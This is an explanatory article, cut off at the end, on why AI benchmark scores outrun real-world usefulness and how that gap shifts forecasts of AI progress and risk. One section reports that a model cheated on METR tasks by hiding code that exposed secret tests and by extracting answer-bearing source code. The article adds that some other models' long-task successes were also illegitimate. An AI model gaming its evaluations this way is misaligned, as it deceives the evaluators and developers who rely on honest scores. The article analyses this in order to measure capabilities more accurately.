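# What the gap between AI benchmark scores and real-world usefulness means for forecasts of AI progress and risk

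## What is the gap between AI benchmark scores and usefulness, and how is it explained?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Usefulness is how much a system improves real work after accounting for the time people spend checking, correcting and integrating its output. Benchmark scores have risen very fast in recent years, but effects on finished work have risen far less, even in computer programming, where the use of AI is most advanced. Researchers disagree about why. The disagreement matters beyond programming because forecasts of when AI will transform the economy, speed up AI research or become dangerous mostly start from benchmark results.

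### The two measures that forecasters extend

The best-known measure is the time horizon, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because people could not easily tell what a benchmark percentage meant in practice.

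METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (Where it has no reliable human times, it falls back on expert estimates or on times from quality checks.) An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. Rearranged, the curve is

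p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, at a higher success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so t has to shrink until (t/h)^k equals one quarter. In an early essay on the measure, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied this to the best system of the time. Its horizon was about an hour at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%, which makes k roughly 1. At 99%, the same curve gives less than a minute. Epoch warned that the data cannot really support an estimate that far out, and METR agrees. Still, it gives some idea of how much shorter tasks must be before a system that "can do one-hour tasks" completes them reliably.

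*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a 2025 paper on METR's results, puts the gap between the two values at two doublings. It estimates that if a model can do a task half the time now, a model will be able to do it four times in five about 14 months later.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run unattended. The estimates are also imprecise. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR also acknowledges that the 80% values are not independent of the 50% ones, since a two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and the bottom separately. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time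 horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the pace since August 2025 is 16.4 points, according to the Russian outlet ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Points on this scale do not translate into hours of work, but the index has the advantage of using more than one test. It can still have the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it combines. When METR used Anthropic's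 own benchmark index to estimate how much faster that company's models were improving, it cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real gain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

### Code written and code shipped

The gap is easiest to see in programming, because programmers leave records at every stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is written and stored. It studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; "sync" agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches; and "async" agents, which work on a task on their own and then propose a change.

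They paired each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, since a comparison developer from the same year might have been using AI privately. They tracked both for 30 weeks. The table shows the effects in weeks 21 to 30, from the smallest unit of work to the largest. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and accept changes, and a release is a finished version for users.

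| Stage | Autocomplete | Sync agents | All tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3x |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by as much as 180%, and releases rose by 30%. The 180% includes async agents, but the 30% is the sum of the effects of autocomplete and sync agents only, because async agents cannot publish releases themselves. The release figure is also less certain, because it leaves out every developer who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. Among the sync tools, Claude Code users released 29% more, while the estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's tools were close to zero. The evidence for commits is firmer. The same analysis of Docker, a popular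 coding tool without AI, gave a lasting effect of 23%, compared with 109% for sync agents.

The authors then checked whether people used the additional software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Chrome extensions more than doubled, and a long decline in new Android apps stopped. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. On iOS, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

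Their explanation for the shrinking gains is a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort such as review. If output below rises by a factor A while human effort stays fixed, output at the next stage rises by

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the lower stage's output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily that output can stand in for human effort. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, so more of one has limited value without more of the other. The paper's best fit for autocomplete is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. With the 3.28-fold rise in lines of code, the formula gives gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the five later stages, close to the measured gains. Under the same formula, even an infinite amount of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

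The result is striking, but choosing two parameters to match five numbers is not a severe test, and the authors call the model highly stylised. The model also underpredicts what agents achieve at the middle stages, which the authors attribute to agents doing some of the later work themselves. They think the gap may narrow as this continues.

### Overstated scores, late use and missing abilities

The model does not explain why human effort at the later stages is a constraint. People may have to review AI-written code slowly because the code isn't very good, or firms may not have rearranged their staff yet. Demirer gave some support to both explanations when he discussed the findings with Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school. He said that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI is not good at. Others reflect workflows from before AI, and he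 advised making teams smaller and moving people towards the end of the process.

One explanation for the gap, benchmark overstatement, is that test scores exceed what a system can do in real work. METR describes its own tasks as self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. It counts a task as two hours long if a new hire or freelancer would need two hours, though an experienced colleague who already has the background would be faster. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic test. Training increases the overstatement. Tasks that a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, so developers train their models heavily on the kind of task that benchmarks contain.

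Two examples from Epoch AI show the gap. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks there, described on its podcast a test in which AI systems have to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing its code. They rebuilt one whose original has about 16,000 lines of code, which he guessed would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. Yet in February 2026, an agent asked to move an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site copied the main text but made up the footnotes, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). The rebuilding task came with an exact specification. Moving the article involved a fiddly web interface, and METR has measured time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for that sort of visual computer use.

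Newer models have not closed the gap. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to OpenAI figures that ixbt.com reported in November 2026. They succeed at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run and 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. METR had warned since May that its test suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

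Benchmark scores are still informative. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, points out that a model with a high score on a set of science questions will answer similar questions well. The problem comes when people infer from the score that the model can do science.

Diffusion lag is the delay between a capability becoming available and its wide use in firms and institutions. If this explains the gap, the scores may be about right, and the benefits are late because organisations change slowly. Epoch's essay on time horizons uses email as an example. Models write a decent email faster than any person, but to take over someone's correspondence they would need that person's calendar, a record of past conversations and answers to many privacy questions. Setting that up takes years, even if the model needs no improvement. In the GitHub study, every developer in the treated group had already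 adopted AI tools, so reluctance to try them can't explain the shrinking gains. Any lag there must come later, from reviewers, employers or the public, who may take time to discover new apps. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell whether the public is slow to find the apps or the apps are bad.

In the mixed case, firms are right not to adopt a system because it lacks an ability that the tests don't measure. Adoption would pick up only once the system gained that ability. From outside, this looks just like diffusion lag, since the tools are on sale and people aren't using them. In the email example, setup can give the model access to a calendar, but the model may still lack the ability to judge what the calendar's owner would agree to.

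Surveys of people who don't use AI give only limited evidence of why they don't. Epoch cites a 2025 survey by Lockey and colleagues in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of those, 58% said that the tools were not helpful, required or used in their jobs, while only 14% said that they did not understand how to use them. Taken at face value, these answers favour the mixed case, but people are poor judges of what AI can do. Epoch also cites a quiz about GPT-4's abilities in which the median participant did worse than someone who answered "50%" every time.

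All of these explanations can be true at once, within a single firm or even a single task, and how much of the gap each accounts for probably varies by occupation.

### Why forecasters need an answer

Most timeline forecasts extend a measured trend until it reaches a milestone. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that, if their results generalise to real software work, AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, then reads off when the line crosses a working day (8 hours), a week (40), a month (167) and a year (2,000). It describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace a product.

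Part of the uncertainty is about the shape of the trend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model in which one parameter controls whether each doubling comes faster than the last. According to METR, changing that parameter alone can move the first "automated coder" from 2028 to 2050. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

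What the line means is a separate problem, and more data of the same kind won't solve it. In its note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon would do a three-year project with a manager's regular feedback, as an employee does, or do the whole job alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so there is no right answer, but a forecaster has to choose one anyway. The Epoch writer with the invented footnotes did this openly for another of his tasks, rebuilding an interactive economic model, which he thought would take a person several days. He expected horizons of about a day by the end of 2026, but gave AI only a 10% chance of doing the job properly by then because it had so many parts.

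In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between forecast and real-world horizons is growing every month. If he is right, adjusting today's scores downward once would not be enough.

Diffusion lag is a different problem from inflated scores because it changes what happens after a capability arrives, not the forecast date of its arrival. If the scores are too high, a forecaster has to work out which dates move and how far. If the scores are right but use is late, the questions are what happens while the capability goes unused and when people will adopt it.

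## What happens to a timeline forecast if benchmarks overstate ability?

If benchmarks overstate ability, the forecast dates move later. A constant overstatement delays every milestone by the same number of months, while one that grows as models improve delays distant milestones more than near ones.

### Errors in level and errors in rate

Suppose that the measured time horizon doubles every D months and that a model's real horizon is the measured one divided by a constant, K. (The capital letter distinguishes it from the k in METR's curve, which sets the steepness.) Getting from a measured horizon of H hours to a milestone of M hours takes log2(M/H) doublings. If the scores are K times too high, it takes log2(K) doublings more, so

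delay = D × log2(K)

Neither M nor H appears in the result, so the delay is the same for a milestone one year away as for one ten years away. The delay also grows slowly with K, so overstating ability by a factor of 100 adds fewer than seven doubling times.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that tabulates METR's data, lists METR's estimate of a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings, or about 15 months at four months per doubling. If this estimate is ten times too high, the true starting point is 1.2 hours, and the extra 3.3 doublings would add about 13 months.

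An error in rate behaves differently. If scores double every four months but real ability doubles every D′ months, then

delay = (D′ − D) × log2(M/H)

and the distance to the milestone matters. With a real doubling time of seven months, the working month arrives after about 27 months, 11 later than forecast. A working year of 2,000 hours slips by 22 months. When both errors are present they make each other worse, because each of the 3.3 extra doublings now takes seven months.

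| Real doubling time | Starting level correct | Starting level ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15 months (mid-2027) | 28 months (mid-2028) |
| 7 months | 27 months (spring 2028) | 50 months (spring 2030) |

Both doubling times have some basis in METR's data. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019, and METR's current fit for models since 2023 gives about 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158. Across that interval, a tenfold overstatement of ability would make a forecast 11 to 17 months too early.

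If real ability grows more slowly than the scores, then K must be growing. If scores doubled every four months and real ability every seven, K would double about every nine months, or grow 2.4-fold each year. Evaluators can check for this growth by comparing test scores with human judgements of the same work over several generations of models.

Some forecasters expect each doubling to come faster than the last, which makes an error in level matter less. If each doubling takes a fraction s less time than the one before, n doublings take

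T(n) = D × (1 − (1 − s)^n) / s

With D at four months and s at 10%, the working month arrives after 13 months if the scores are right and after 21 if they are ten times too high. The delay is 8 months, rather than the 13 it would be with a constant doubling time, because the extra doublings come at the end, when each takes the least time. On this curve all future doublings together take only 40 months, so no overstatement could delay the working month by more than 27. The infinite horizon this implies at 40 months shouldn't be taken literally, but the formula shows why a forecaster who believes in a strongly accelerating trend can treat a tenfold error as minor.

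The calculation holds if the trend speeds up because long tasks stop requiring new skills after some point. But if it speeds up because AI is accelerating AI research, overstated scores also overstate how much AI can help with that research, and the acceleration itself starts later than forecast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the increase to AI. But METR measured the acceleration with a benchmark index, so the finding can't show whether benchmarks mislead. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

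### How large is the overstatement?

The most direct way to estimate K is to have both a program and people score the same work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. The researchers ran the developers' own tests, which the agent never saw, on its code. They then read a sample of its submissions to judge whether the project could merge the code (accept it into the main version) without substantial further work.

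The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. The researchers read 15 submissions and found none fit to merge. Four of them had passed the tests, but none of those four included adequate tests of its own, and three had poor documentation. All 15 had at least three of the five kinds of problem on the researchers' list. The difference between the pass rate and the share fit to merge came from the scoring, not from unusually hard tasks. This model had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, so passing 38% of 1.3-hour tasks is about what we would expect.

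This study doesn't yield a usable K, since zero successes out of 15 can't produce a 50% horizon, but it does give a rough idea of the labour saved. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole job took the original developer. So the agent had done perhaps two-thirds of the work, not counting review time. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them were not the projects' own developers. The two projects also have stricter standards than most software does.

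METR (2026) published a larger follow-up that March. Four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The changes were solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change, and it mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR expressed the AI results as a share of that baseline.

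Even after this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes by the automatic score and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. METR puts the overstatement at roughly seven times. The factor is large because success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the pass rate greatly shortens the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A K of seven delays a forecast by 11 months if the time horizon doubles every four months, or by 20 months if it doubles every seven months.

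Seven may be too high. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after review. METR doesn't claim that the agents are incapable of passing review, and thinks that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The time scale may also exaggerate the gap. If the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's suite exists in SWE-bench too, agents would need little improvement to get from 8 minutes to 30. Getting from 30 to 50 would take about three months at a four-month doubling time.

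Comparing benchmarks with the use of AI inside companies gives a much larger figure. Naam estimates that the real horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, after his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes in Google's. He says that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If horizons double every four months, these factors would delay a forecast by about 20 and 21 months.

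However, those factors mix overstatement with a difference in units. METR counts the hours a newcomer would need, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If so, perhaps only a factor of three or four is left for everything else. The speed difference between newcomers and experts belongs in K if the milestone is a month of an experienced researcher's work, but not if it is a month of a newly hired contractor's. Naam's benchmark figures are also estimates, made by converting ECI scores into horizons with a rule of thumb.

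### What a higher success rate costs

The same test can also give a much shorter horizon if a forecaster requires a higher success rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph with a 50% bar does not show anything about reliable performance. Metavert's page gives METR's values for six models at two success rates. The last two columns below are calculated from those values.

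| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Delay at a 4-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 | 10 months |
| GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 | 13 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 | 11 months |
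| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Apr 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 | 10 months |

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons shows no trend, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% seems to delay the forecast by about ten months without changing the growth rate. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend. But the constant ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because in METR's formula it is always 4^(1/k). It therefore depends only on the steepness of the fitted curve, which the same few hundred tasks determine. The ratio also changes when the tasks change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older suite, no better than earlier models. Its 50% horizon hardly differed between the older and newer suites.

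Running an agent again does not always overcome its unreliability. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third and fails every time on another third. Repeated attempts help only with the remaining third, and only if someone can tell which attempt worked.

Multiplying the factors assumes that success on reviewed work declines with task length in the same way as success on tests, and the SWE-bench sample is too small to check that. If the assumption holds, a K of seven for human review and a ratio of six for reliability combine to about 40, which would delay a forecast by about 21 months at a four-month doubling time.

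### When the estimate depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR (2026) found more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

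METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, but this removes all the data for several of the long tasks, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months at a four-month doubling time. At that rate, the model was still more than 15 months short of a time horizon of one working month if cheating counts as failure, but it had already passed that point if cheating counts as success.

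None of the rules measures how often the model would have succeeded without cheating, which is what the forecaster wants to know. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such run as a failure can make the horizon too short. Counting them all as successes certainly makes it too long. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but because the assessment relies partly on the trend, a forecaster can't use it as a fresh test of the trend.

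Other models besides GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. Metavert reports that in METR's review of models from February and March 2026, at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Cheating therefore inflates the longest measured horizons most, and forecasts start from those.

### Does the gap widen with newer models?

A forecaster needs to know whether K is growing as well as how large it is, but there is much less evidence on its growth. METR's March 2026 study is the best source because it covers five models. Dividing the automatic horizon by the maintainers' horizon gives K for each model, calculated here from METR's rounded minutes.

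| Model | Automatic score | Maintainers' decisions | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

If scores doubled every four months and real ability every seven, K should have about tripled over the 15 months between the first model and the last. K did rise from 2 to 6, but it reached 20 in between, and its starting value depends on horizons of two and four minutes, where rounding alone could change the answer. GPT-5's poor result seems to reflect its developer as much as its release date, since METR found its code quality well below that of Anthropic's models. METR's interval for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months slower for reviewed work to 2 months faster,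 and METR declines to draw any conclusion.

Pass rates show a similar pattern. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the automatic score. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable work barely rose, but many code changes that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. These changes suggest that acceptable work follows the test scores after a delay, and on an exponential trend a constant delay is equivalent to a constant K.

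Naam's evidence for a widening gap is that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. The data come from real tasks inside a leading AI company rather than from a benchmark. But four months covers only about one doubling on the benchmark trend, and OpenAI updated its method for the data in November. Employees may also hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even if ability were rising quickly.

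Developers train heavily on checkable tasks, which gives him a plausible mechanism, since such training may improve test scores faster than anything else. In METR's November 2026 update, models kept improving exponentially on some checkable tasks but were weaker where the work required judgement. Newsroom America reported, for instance, that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This gap was measured at only one date, though, and it might not grow. Researchers in METR's 2025 study saw agents make decent progress on documentation and code quality, and thought that AI judges might eventually supply a training signal for such goals.

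Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. A gap that stays constant in percentage points can grow or shrink when measured in hours, so whether K is constant depends partly on the scale.

### How tests can understate ability

K can also be less than one, and then the same formula moves the milestone earlier. If a test measures only half of a model's real horizon, the forecast date is one doubling time too late.

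Benchmarks understate ability most often because of weak prompting and basic software around the model. METR's 2025 study used a simple agent without specialised tools or much computing power, and METR said the result was not an upper bound. The SWE-bench runs in the 2026 study came from Epoch AI, whose scores tend to be lower than those the developers report. Small budgets also lower scores, because an agent that runs out of tokens (the units of text a model processes) fails a task it might have finished. METR therefore checks whether the budget was sufficient.

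Broken tasks also lower scores. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were flawed. The effect on a time horizon depends on the success rate used to define it. If 10% of tasks are impossible and the curve relating success to task length has a steepness of 1, a model has to solve 89% of the sound tasks to show 80% success overall. It reaches that rate only on tasks half as long, so its 80% horizon halves, while its 50% horizon falls by a fifth. Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may therefore come from faulty tests rather than unreliable models.

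Flaws in a benchmark can also have the opposite effect. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that some of the problems had probably appeared in models' training data.

Using only public models understates ability in a different way. According to Metavert's summary, METR's risk report for early 2026 put the public frontier at 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. It judged that companies' unreleased models were probably at 16 hours or more for 50% and 3 to 4 hours for 80%. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the public figures were four to six months behind on the 80% measure. Counting unreleased models would therefore make a forecast earlier, by about half as much as requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay it.

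### Forecasting from a saturated test

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks, and METR's suite was close to that point by spring 2026. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so each of those tasks is a fifth of the evidence at that length. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

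Saturation can distort a trend in either direction. If a new model solves the same long tasks as its predecessor, the test can't measure the improvement and progress seems to slow. If it solves almost all of them, there are too few failures to locate the curve, and the estimated horizon can jump. The starting point of the forecast then becomes very uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, or 3.5 doublings. Moving from one end to the other shifts the forecast by 14 months, slightly more than a tenfold overstatement would. When METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, the estimate fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, which shifts the forecast by about one month.

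Marcus points out that the suite has plenty of room left at 80% success. For the early Claude Mythos Preview, the interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours at 50% success and from 1.6 to 6.7 hours at 80%, so using the higher threshold narrows the uncertainty a little, from about 11 months to about 8. But broken tasks distort the 80% horizon most.

Saturation also affects which models appear in the trend. METR publishes an estimate only when it is confident in the number. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a time horizon, and its report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave no number that METR considered reliable. METR's limited staff time explains some of the omissions. But when the strongest models are the hardest to measure, a line through the published estimates may miss the change in the pace of progress that forecasters are looking for.

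Without direct measurements, forecasters estimate time horizons from other capability indexes. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, this implies a doubling every 4.3 months, in line with METR's own trend. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar conversion from Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best models can now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The conversion is based on older models that METR could measure, so applying it to newer ones assumes that the relationship holds beyond the range of the test. Any overstatement in the old horizons also carries over into the new ones.

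The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update should reduce the need for such conversions, but they also break the continuity of the series. When METR last changed its suite, in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models and reported that the new values generally fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). Those intervals were so wide that a several-fold change in K could have gone unnoticed.

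## Which forecasts does slow adoption delay?

Slow adoption delays only events that depend on many people or firms using AI, such as economic growth. It mostly doesn't delay faster research inside an AI company, because the company can use a new model as soon as it has trained one. If benchmark scores overstate what models can do, both will come later than forecast, since nobody can use an ability that a model lacks. The table compares the two explanations for the gap across four events that forecasters often try to date.

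| Forecast | Benchmark overstatement | Diffusion lag |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D automation | Moves later. The systems have to do the research, and they can't do it yet. | Barely moves. AI companies use their own systems first. It moves later if weak sales leave them short of computing power. |
| Misuse | Moves later, but perhaps less for attacks whose success is easy to check, since benchmarks measure such tasks best. | Barely moves. Attackers are often early users. |
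| Economy-wide effects | Moves later. Firms gain little from work that they have to redo. | Moves later, by the time that firms need to reorganise. |
| Loss of human control | Moves later. Weaker systems are easier to contain and speed up AI research less. | Barely moves. Companies run their most capable agents internally before they release them. |

Both delays apply in full only to the economic forecast. If scores are seven times too high and horizons double every four months, a system that firms can rely on arrives 11 months late, and firms cannot begin much of their reorganisation until then. The economy could trail AI research even if firms adopted AI promptly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate the "narrow" abilities that help with AI research from the "broad" ones that other work needs, and the narrow ones may improve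 much faster.

### Why AI companies hardly wait

Most of a firm's delay in adopting AI comes from buying the system, connecting it to private data, getting approval and learning to check the results. An AI company skips much of this, because its staff built the system and are experts in the work it does. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, and its employees were already using such models in their research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

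OpenAI's figures suggest that the adoption lag can be short inside an AI company. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a company chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI, which rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and July and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump began when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, spending roughly quadrupled within weeks of that access.

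AI companies still face some delays. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automatability, the point at which AI can match human researchers' improvements at the same cost, from actual automation, which slow diffusion or regulation could delay.

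But changing working practices can't make up for an ability the model lacks. If a tenfold overstatement means a model needs another 13 months of progress before it can do a month-long research project, its developer has to wait those 13 months too. The overstatement may be smaller for some AI research than for most office work, because a program can quickly check whether a training run became cheaper. It is probably larger for choosing what to study.

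### What the laboratories report about their own research

Public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, so forecasters need figures from inside the companies. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen to eight times its earlier level. These figures measure coding, which is an early stage of the work. In the GitHub study, lines of code rose 17-fold while releases rose by 30%, so an eightfold rise in code could come with a small gain in research.

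Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads", with people supervising only the general direction. This share was 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The estimate is limited because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and because the tasks Claude leads may be the easy ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps a person pick apples. If the robot picks only the low-hanging fruit, its share of the apples overstates how much sooner the tree will be bare.

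If the tasks Claude leads really did take up 26% of researchers' time and now take none, the researchers would work 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help on other tasks would add to that speedup, and it collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks. In the same Anthropic data, Claude completed no tasks fully autonomously.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern" which, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam used OpenAI's own data to argue that its models were much less capable than this suggests. Even on tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. The length of task at which they succeeded 80% of the time was no greater in July than its average over the first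 seven months of the year.

Both accounts can be true. A system may finish some jobs that take days when the instructions are clear and someone corrects it, yet fail at one short job in seven when left alone. That failure rate matters more for a forecast of full automation, because a long project contains many short jobs, and an unattended system has to do each one correctly or notice its own mistakes.

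### Has AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic?

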